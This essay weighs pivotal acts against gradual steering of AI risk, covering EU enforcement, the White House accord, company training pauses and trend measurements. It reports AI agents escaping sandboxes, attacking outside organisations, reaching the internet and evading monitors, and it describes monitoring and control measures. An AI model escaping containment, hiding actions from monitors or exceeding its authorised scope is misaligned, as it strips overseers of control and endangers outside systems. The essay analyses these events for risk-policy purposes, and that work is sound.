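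The immune system is a plan of this sort. Its designers must build reliable emitters, governments must install them nearly everywhere, the detectors must work, and somebody must have the authority to fire. But many gradual measures don't depend on one another. Better computer security, for instance, hinders a hostile AI whether or not any government signs a treaty. If ten independent measures each had only a 10 percent chance of being enough to prevent a catastrophe, the chance that at least one was enough would be about 65 percent. Bensinger's point is therefore a stronger objection to Critch's example than to the looser steering Kulveit has in mind, though Critch's example has the advantage of a definite end state that critics can examine.

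One participant suggested two simpler outcomes for a pivotal process: nobody ever builds autonomous AGI, or nobody builds it until researchers have solved alignment. Both have a clear, safe endpoint and need no pulse weapons, but somebody would still have to enforce them everywhere.

### Whether the tidy problem is the easier one

Kulveit thinks demanding one nameable solution is a mistake. He calls the pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", a phrase from the writer David Chapman. The search for a pivotal act replaces the messy, ambiguous problem of reducing AI risk with a tidy one, for which people can invent specific stories about nanobots that destroy GPUs. But he thinks the tidy problem is harder than the original because it excludes every solution made of many parts. He challenged readers to name a single pivotal act from the past three billion years.

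He also thinks that one sharp division leads to others. Once people have divided acts into weak and pivotal ones, they call an AI strong if it can perform a pivotal act and weak if it can't. They then conclude that a tool for understanding weak systems will be useless on strong ones. Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* describes the resulting picture, in which harmless systems can't help solve alignment and systems that could help will kill everyone by default. This picture leaves out the systems in between, which are the ones most gradual measures would have to work on. Whether such systems exist depends on how smoothly AI advances.

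Bensinger answered that the tidy problem only seems harder, because it makes people describe actual events in order, and the difficulty is then easier to see and feel. People who stay vague can avoid facing the trade-offs, and he doubted that their optimism rests on any real analysis. He also thought that three billion years without the need for a pivotal act are very weak evidence about whether AGI will require one, because AGI is new to the world.

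He is surely right about the last point, and about vagueness. But a plan can be concrete without depending on one event. A gradualist could state the yearly risk, list the measures that would lower it, estimate how much each contributes, and explain why they wouldn't all fail together. Kulveit and Critch did none of this in their exchanges with him, and Bensinger offered no comparable figures for a pivotal act. Such figures would be mostly guesswork, as Kulveit might reply, but they would still show whether a set of measures could work even on its supporters' own guesses.

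## What regulation, company coordination and safety culture have achieved

Gradual steering had its first serious test in 2026. The European Union began enforcing rules for advanced AI models, the White House got six companies to make a joint promise, and OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work for safety reasons.

A measure does little to answer Yudkowsky's argument if it restrains one careful company while several others catch up. It has to bind both the leading developers and those behind them, even when a company could pull ahead by dropping it. Outsiders also need a way to check that companies comply, because a developer that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too.

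### The European Union's new powers

The EU's AI Act binds the leading developers, at least on paper. It sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to request technical documents from these companies, test their models, order corrections and issue fines. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

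A fine of three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' sales, so a company that expected to gain more by skipping a precaution might pay it. Losing the European market would hurt the company much more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to use its full range of powers, up to removing a model from the market.

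The Act also covers many of the developers that trail the leaders, because it applies to anyone who offers such a model in the EU. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act. A developer that offers nothing in the EU largely escapes it.

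The EU has postponed another part of the law, its rules for high-risk systems. These now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The delay may make the EU look less determined, but it does not affect the duties of companies that build frontier models.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can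 evaluate a model itself.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models also attacked outside organisations during tests. In early November the European Commission asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explaining that the companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

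This is a serious weakness in the outside check, because a regulator that depends on companies' reports cannot learn about incidents the companies have missed. The open letter makes a related complaint, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about test results and how much compute a company uses.

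It is also unclear how far the law covers a model that its developer is still testing, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as a central question in the investigation. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, a developer answers to the regulator only after its containment has failed. That may be enough for an intrusion that people can investigate and repair, but it would be too late for a system that could kill everybody.

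Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts some research. This broader reading of the Act would let the Commission examine a company's precautions as well as the damage. The same people expected formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

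Before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Four months in, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic several rounds of questions but had not opened a formal case against either. Investigations take time, so this is not yet a failure. But the Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A fine against a leading American AI company would probably bring a similar reaction, which the Commission has to be willing to face.

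### American states and the White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states have passed their own. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028, which should give outsiders a formal role in checking companies' claims. California also had AI bills in September 2026. A state law can have effects well beyond the state, since a developer is unlikely to run a different safety programme for each state. But neither the New York law nor the Illinois audit requirement was in force during the incidents of 2026, and Congress could still override state rules.

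The federal government has preferred to rely on a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor or evaluator check it again, and have a board committee receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

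The signatories agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems or reach them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents, so the accord at least addresses a real failure. It also includes Meta, unlike the EU's code.

However, the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he also described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The accord covers only the companies that signed, so it leaves out the Chinese developers that release models a few months behind the frontier. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits based on very different tests.

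The missing auditor also makes it harder for competitors to trust each other. A company should find it easier to keep a promise that all its rivals have also made, because it does not expect to lose ground by doing so. But it has to believe that the others are complying, and an audit of unknown strictness, by an auditor the rival chose, will not reassure it much. The signatories did agree to meet regularly and develop common standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law later. A federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

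### Companies that stopped their own work

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how competition can weaken a safety commitment. The policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

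Bensinger's worry about delaying careful projects is a reasonable argument for this change. But a pledge with this exception lapses when the race is closest and companies have the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work later in the year. Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from the companies' own statements.

| Company and time | What stopped | Background | Length |
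|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that its Astra model had critical cyber abilities | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced in August | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Its models had attacked three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
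| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

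OpenAI described its August pause as part of a temporary slowdown in scaling. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The changes OpenAI made during the pause may matter more than the two weeks it lost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model handles at each step. The system passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, and OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strictly and removed shared services that an agent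 might attack.

These improvements can keep reducing the risk after training resumes, as gradual steering requires, but they also keep costing money. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing bill for the activity it covers, and a rival without it avoids that expense. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, which again raises the problem of safeguards that share flaws.

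OpenAI paused training in September after a model reached the internet despite the August repairs. Before resuming, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used. They escaped from their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to hold them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI closed these routes. It then said it had found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder ways may remain.

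Outsiders helped check this work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, although training had resumed three weeks earlier. The review shows that outsiders with enough access can find important faults, but these reviewers had no authority to keep training on hold until they were satisfied.

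Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a finished model is a stronger sign of restraint than postponing an unfinished one, because the company has already paid for most of the work and gets no sales in return.

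In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this.

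*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model until January at the earliest. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that it had acted as a precaution, not in response to an incident. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time. It says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

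Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. If a company trained such a model every four months, the wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research for about an eighth of the time. The company could still use its previous model during the wait, so the rule would slow research by considerably less than an eighth. The rule's main value may be the chance to find a dangerous flaw before the company uses the model to develop its successor.

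### The price of a pause, and who pays it

Supporters of gradual steering can fairly point out that companies stopped work even though doing so hurt them. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. It later said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. The simplest pessimistic forecast, that competition would never let a leading company stop, was wrong.

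Nobody outside these companies can say how much they gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule and will not see when pretraining starts. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing ahead of selling shares to the public, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

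Anthropic kept releasing products, however. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day he announced the six-week delay. Index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought, but it does not suggest that they saw the delay as a heavy sacrifice. This could encourage a gradualist, since restraint is easier to repeat when a company gives up little. But it also means that we can learn little from the delay about what Anthropic would do if it had much more to lose.

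Anthropic may have sacrificed more in an earlier decision. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. Four months is a much harder test than six weeks. But a company that holds back a release can still use the model internally, where it may speed up research on the next one.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and neither stopped all work. OpenAI says the first did not halt all research. Both pauses followed an accident. Pausing after an accident works well if the early accidents are small and instructive, but it gives no protection against a first accident that nobody survives. Anthropic's November delay is the most useful example for a gradualist, because the company says no incident forced it to act.

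Rivals did not have to stop either. OpenAI halted training on 20 September, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days later. In early November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which was rated critical for cybersecurity. Each company must have done most of the work on its model beforehand, so it may not have taken advantage of the other's pause. Still, the releases show that a pause at one company changes little about what customers, attackers and other developers can obtain.

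Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each run an independent 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe in a year. The combined risk is 2.97 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk by a fifth, the total falls to 2.77 percent, and if all three do so, it falls to 2.38 percent. In this example, a safety improvement that all three developers adopt reduces the total risk about three times as much as one that only one adopts. The 2.77 percent figure assumes that the other two developers stay as careful as before. If one developer pauses and the others use the time to catch up and then race harder, some of the gain disappears.

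### Pressure from staff and peers

Employees, like laws and public pledges, can restrain a developer. They may refuse to take certain risks, leave, or choose a more careful employer. This pressure is part of what people mean by safety culture, and there was a good deal of it in 2026. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had over 1,100 signatories at its launch. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. A resignation on those terms is better evidence of sincere fear than a signature because it involves a much larger sacrifice.

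The effect of resignations on companies is harder to establish. A resignation may alert the public, but it also leaves the company with one fewer worried employee. If the most cautious people keep leaving, those who decide whether to resume training will on average be less cautious. Critch's concern about how a company's plans affect who works there also applies to resignations.

Amodei describes a more promising mechanism. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few recruits have done this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company sets an example and its competitors copy it for commercial reasons.

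This is the kind of incentive that Kulveit wants people to look for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the mechanism is real but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit. His larger objection is that Anthropic is running two races at once, and that by competing to build superintelligence it pushes others to do the same. He considers even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate". He also argues, and Amodei admits, that a company could set an example from second place.

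The mechanism probably works best when recruits can see a company's practices and companies compete for the same few people. It would have much less effect on a developer that none of these people want to join, or one that hires mainly in another country.

Meta has resisted some of these pressures and accepted others. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. In November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, sounded much more alarmed in an essay. A mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude had just announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and Wang took this as a sign that models were now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field. He also expected them to automate AI research.

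Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint or became a thousand times smarter than they were. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he criticised a "lazy" belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only question left. He opposed handing society over to AI and thought a good outcome would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

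The statement is notable because Meta had been more doubtful than its rivals about slowing down. But The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang did not say whether Meta was on the default path. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), when he clarified his position the next day, he mentioned the Muse delay, the White House accord, and Zuckerberg's proposal that all laboratories devote the vast majority of their compute to serving people instead of to self-improving AI.

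That last proposal could become a real limit if somebody defined and measured it. A company would have to disclose how it divides its compute, and an outsider would have to decide whether, for example, improving a coding assistant counts as serving customers or as speeding up AI research. The proposal would also need a figure, because "the vast majority" might mean 80 percent or 95, and 95 would leave only a quarter as much compute for self-improvement as 80. Until companies settle such points, Wang's essay is evidence of a change in opinion more than in conduct.

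### From pledges to law

Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he compares the opposite view to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposes five principles for federal legislation, because only a law can ensure that every American developer complies.

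Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more capable one, and would have to meet specified safety standards before advancing further.

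Such a law would fix several weaknesses of the 2026 pauses. It would cover internal use, where the summer's accidents happened, and apply to all the leading American companies at once, so none would lose ground to the others by complying. It would also let someone other than the developer decide when a model is safe enough. The gap between the legal waiting period and Anthropic's own 14 days shows how much competition still limits a company that acts alone.

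However, the law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If the law delayed American developers by a full 90 days for each new generation of models, two generations would use up a six-month lead. The loss should be smaller than that, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. But a rule that applies only at home becomes harder to defend as foreign competitors get closer.

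OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. It suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety techniques improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that took away humanity's control over its own future. The main difficulty with the proposal is measurement, since it would require a scale for intelligence above the human level and a test that a capable model could not deliberately fail.

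Some critics want a simpler rule. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts doubted whether Amodei's plan would stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Under a ban, regulators would not have to decide whether each model is safe enough, although they would still need to define the forbidden systems. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

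All of these proposals depend on Congress, and their prospects improved somewhat in November. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. But Trump has resisted new safety rules and can veto a bill. Unless he changes his mind, its supporters will need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Amodei also opposes a broad federal override of state laws, so under his plan the New York and Illinois rules could survive alongside a national one.

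## Whether AI advances gradually enough to be steered

Laws, audits and pauses take time to work, so gradual steering depends on how AI's abilities grow. If each dangerous ability first appears in a weak form, people can notice it and respond before the strong form arrives, but they will have little warning if AI goes from harmless to lethal in one step. Yudkowsky and Bensinger expect a sharp change once AI gains a general ability to solve problems, while Christiano and Kulveit expect weaker versions of each dangerous ability to come first.

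### Where a sharp change would come from

Bensinger argues that physicists, chemists and biologists all reason in similar ways. They form hypotheses, notice anomalies, design experiments and decide which ideas to pursue. Evolution gave people a brain that could model its physical surroundings, and that brain turned out to be good enough for all these sciences without special machinery for any of them. Bensinger expects that an AI system that can reason this way should likewise be able to do so in nearly every field, including the fields that would make it dangerous. He therefore thinks of AGI as a new invention, and in 2022 he denied that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was an early form of it that only needed to grow.

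Kulveit suspected that the disagreement began with people's intuitions. Someone who expects abrupt changes will tend to think of arguments for them, and nobody can easily check intuitions about systems that don't exist yet. Bensinger replied that he had no general belief in discontinuity. He thought some things change smoothly and others don't, and that people have to study each case to find out which. He compared this to denying that everything is a sphere, which doesn't require a grand theory of non-spheres.

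But Bensinger's argument relies heavily on one case, human evolution, and developers don't build AI the way evolution built people. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that Yudkowsky applies the comparison with primates poorly. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence rises, so they don't have to train it at a low level of intelligence and hope that its good behaviour survives a drastic jump. Christiano finds hard thresholds much less plausible than a fast takeoff.

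He applies this to self-improvement, expecting AI to improve AI mainly through ordinary research and development. It would get better at this gradually, with no crucial moment at which it becomes smart enough to improve itself. He also doubts that a powerful AI would conceal its abilities for long, because developers constantly train their systems to produce impressive results, which weeds out systems that hold back. By the time an AI could design molecular machines, earlier ones should have done something only slightly less impressive.

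Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had a similar disagreement with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Both thought the danger came from systems that forecast the consequences of a plan and search for ways around obstacles. Yudkowsky expected a fairly clear difference between such planning and the shallow rules of thumb he saw in existing systems. Shah expected the rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to planning.

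The dispute is also about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky stresses that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time that failure would be fatal. Christiano agrees, but he accuses Yudkowsky of often conflating this with the claim that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures. They also have standards for interpretability that their tools don't yet meet, so they can tell whether the tools are improving.

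Whether AI advances gradually enough to be steered depends on whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. An AI that could actually take over would be in a situation that no weaker AI had been in, and no test could reproduce it exactly. But engineers often learn about a situation they can't reproduce by studying similar ones, and if progress is gradual, as Christiano expects, there will be many similar situations to study.

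Christiano predicted that AI would speed up research noticeably, and that people would see failures they could study, well before AI became catastrophically dangerous. Bensinger and Yudkowsky predicted that the important change would come with general reasoning, and their view didn't require any unusual change in trends before then. This makes their view hard to test, because the smooth trend Christiano expected also fits it if today's systems still lack general reasoning. That defence gets weaker each time AI does something that seemed to require general reasoning.

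### What the trend lines measure

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. METR estimates it by giving models tasks that skilled people have also done. By May 2026 the best models were near the limit of what the test could measure. METR considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks were not long enough.

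METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they also warn in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information, a technology news outlet, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend has neither sped up nor slowed down.

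Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to use for choosing a new research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

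These results fit both Bensinger's and Christiano's accounts. Bensinger could say that today's systems lack judgement and that the sharp change will come when they acquire it, while Christiano could say that abilities arrive at different times and judgement is a late one. If METR repeated the judgement tasks on every new generation of models, a sudden jump in scores would be some evidence for Bensinger's account, and a gradual rise would be some evidence for Christiano's.

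*AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, described AI automating its own development within a few years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that such forecasts and METR's chart both greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that models finished 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes the exaggeration to how benchmark tasks are selected, since a computer must be able to mark them and such tasks are tidier than most real work.

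His data are a useful correction, though four months is a short time to establish a trend, and he found no comparable figures from Anthropic. Also, if the dangerous work is tidy, people would have less time than slow progress on messy work suggests. A hacker, for example, finds out almost immediately whether an attempt has succeeded, so AI may get better at hacking long before it can run a research programme.

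Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, doesn't show a break in the trend either. Lee gives Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-5 scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so the frontier rose by about 15 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024.

Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An average of such scores can rise smoothly even when the individual abilities improve suddenly. If an index covered a hundred abilities, and each jumped from useless to expert within a month but at a different time, the index would rise in a nearly straight line. The dispute is about particular abilities, such as designing a weapon or deceiving an overseer, and a steady index is weak evidence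 of how suddenly any one of them will appear.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Self-improvement is the most likely cause of a break in these trends, and researchers began to measure it in 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and did not find a sustained doubling of its overall pace.

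METR found a faster pace two months later. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

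Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lorica also notes that the overall pace could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

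Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts by saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. His reason is sensible, but the cuts mean that governments would have to plan around a number whose basis they can't see.

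How gradual AI progress looks depends on which models an observer knows about. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone who knew only Anthropic's public models could see a single step up when it released Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The company's unreleased models show that the rate itself has increased. This also surprised specialists such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

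These findings support part of Christiano's forecast. AI has begun to accelerate AI research substantially, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and it has not yet caused a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. This evidence counts against the scenario in which AI improves itself to a lethal level before it has been useful to anyone.

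Christiano also expected that any AI able to double the pace of AI research would greatly accelerate alignment research. The early evidence is less encouraging. Designing a good test of a dangerous ability is safety research, and METR's staff found no use for any of the tests that models designed. This was only one task, and faster gains on benchmarks do not show that AI has doubled the pace of research. Still, if AI helps more with raising scores than with judging what they mean, safety research will fall behind. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI able to do better alignment research than people would already be doing lethally powerful work. No system has reached that level, so nobody has tested his claim.

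It is also unclear whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. If Anthropic keeps working at twice its old speed, it will make as much progress in the next two years as it would once have made in four. But suppose its speed doubles again each time it makes what used to be two years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth would take one year, the next would take six months, the next three months, and so on, so any number of doublings would fit within two years. Real research would hit some limit, such as the supply of chips or the time an experiment takes. Progress in the first year is the same in both cases, so measuring it can't show which will follow. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

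In the second story, AI improves steadily, but this can still cause a sharp change if AI takes over the last tasks that were slowing everything else down. Anthropic's employees told METR that they were about twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but the number can illustrate the point. If AI makes some tasks twelve times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the company will work twice as fast when those tasks make up about 55 percent of its original workload. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the company would work only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 45 percent. If AI learned to do 90 percent of the original workload at twelve times the speed, the company would work almost six times as fast.

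### How a smooth trend can be too fast

Gradual progress helps only if people can keep up with it. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its enforcement powers over advanced models began two years later. If task horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years. If the best models could do a week's work when officials drafted a rule, their successors could do more than a year's work when enforcement began. With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow about a hundredfold, from a week's work to about two years' work. Danger doesn't grow in proportion to the horizon, but a rule that refers to specific abilities or tests could easily be out of date by the time it is enforced.

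The same arithmetic gives the time available for a response. Suppose a system causes a frightening accident, and systems become able to kill everyone when their horizon is *k* times as long as that system's. If horizons double every *D* months, people have *D* × log₂ *k* months to act. If *D* is four and *k* is eight, they have one year. If the response takes two years and *D* is still four, the accident has to involve a system with at most a sixty-fourth of the lethal horizon.

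This suggests two ways to gain time. Shah argued that some safety methods, though they don't solve alignment, raise the level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI could cause extinction. In the example, a method that doubled *k* would add four months to the year, while slowing progress so that horizons doubled every eight months would add a whole year. This difference is one reason to take proposals for pacing AI development seriously, and it shows why AI that accelerates AI research would make gradual steering much harder. If Naam is right that the horizon for real work doubles much more slowly, people have more time. At one doubling a year, people would have three years after the same warning.

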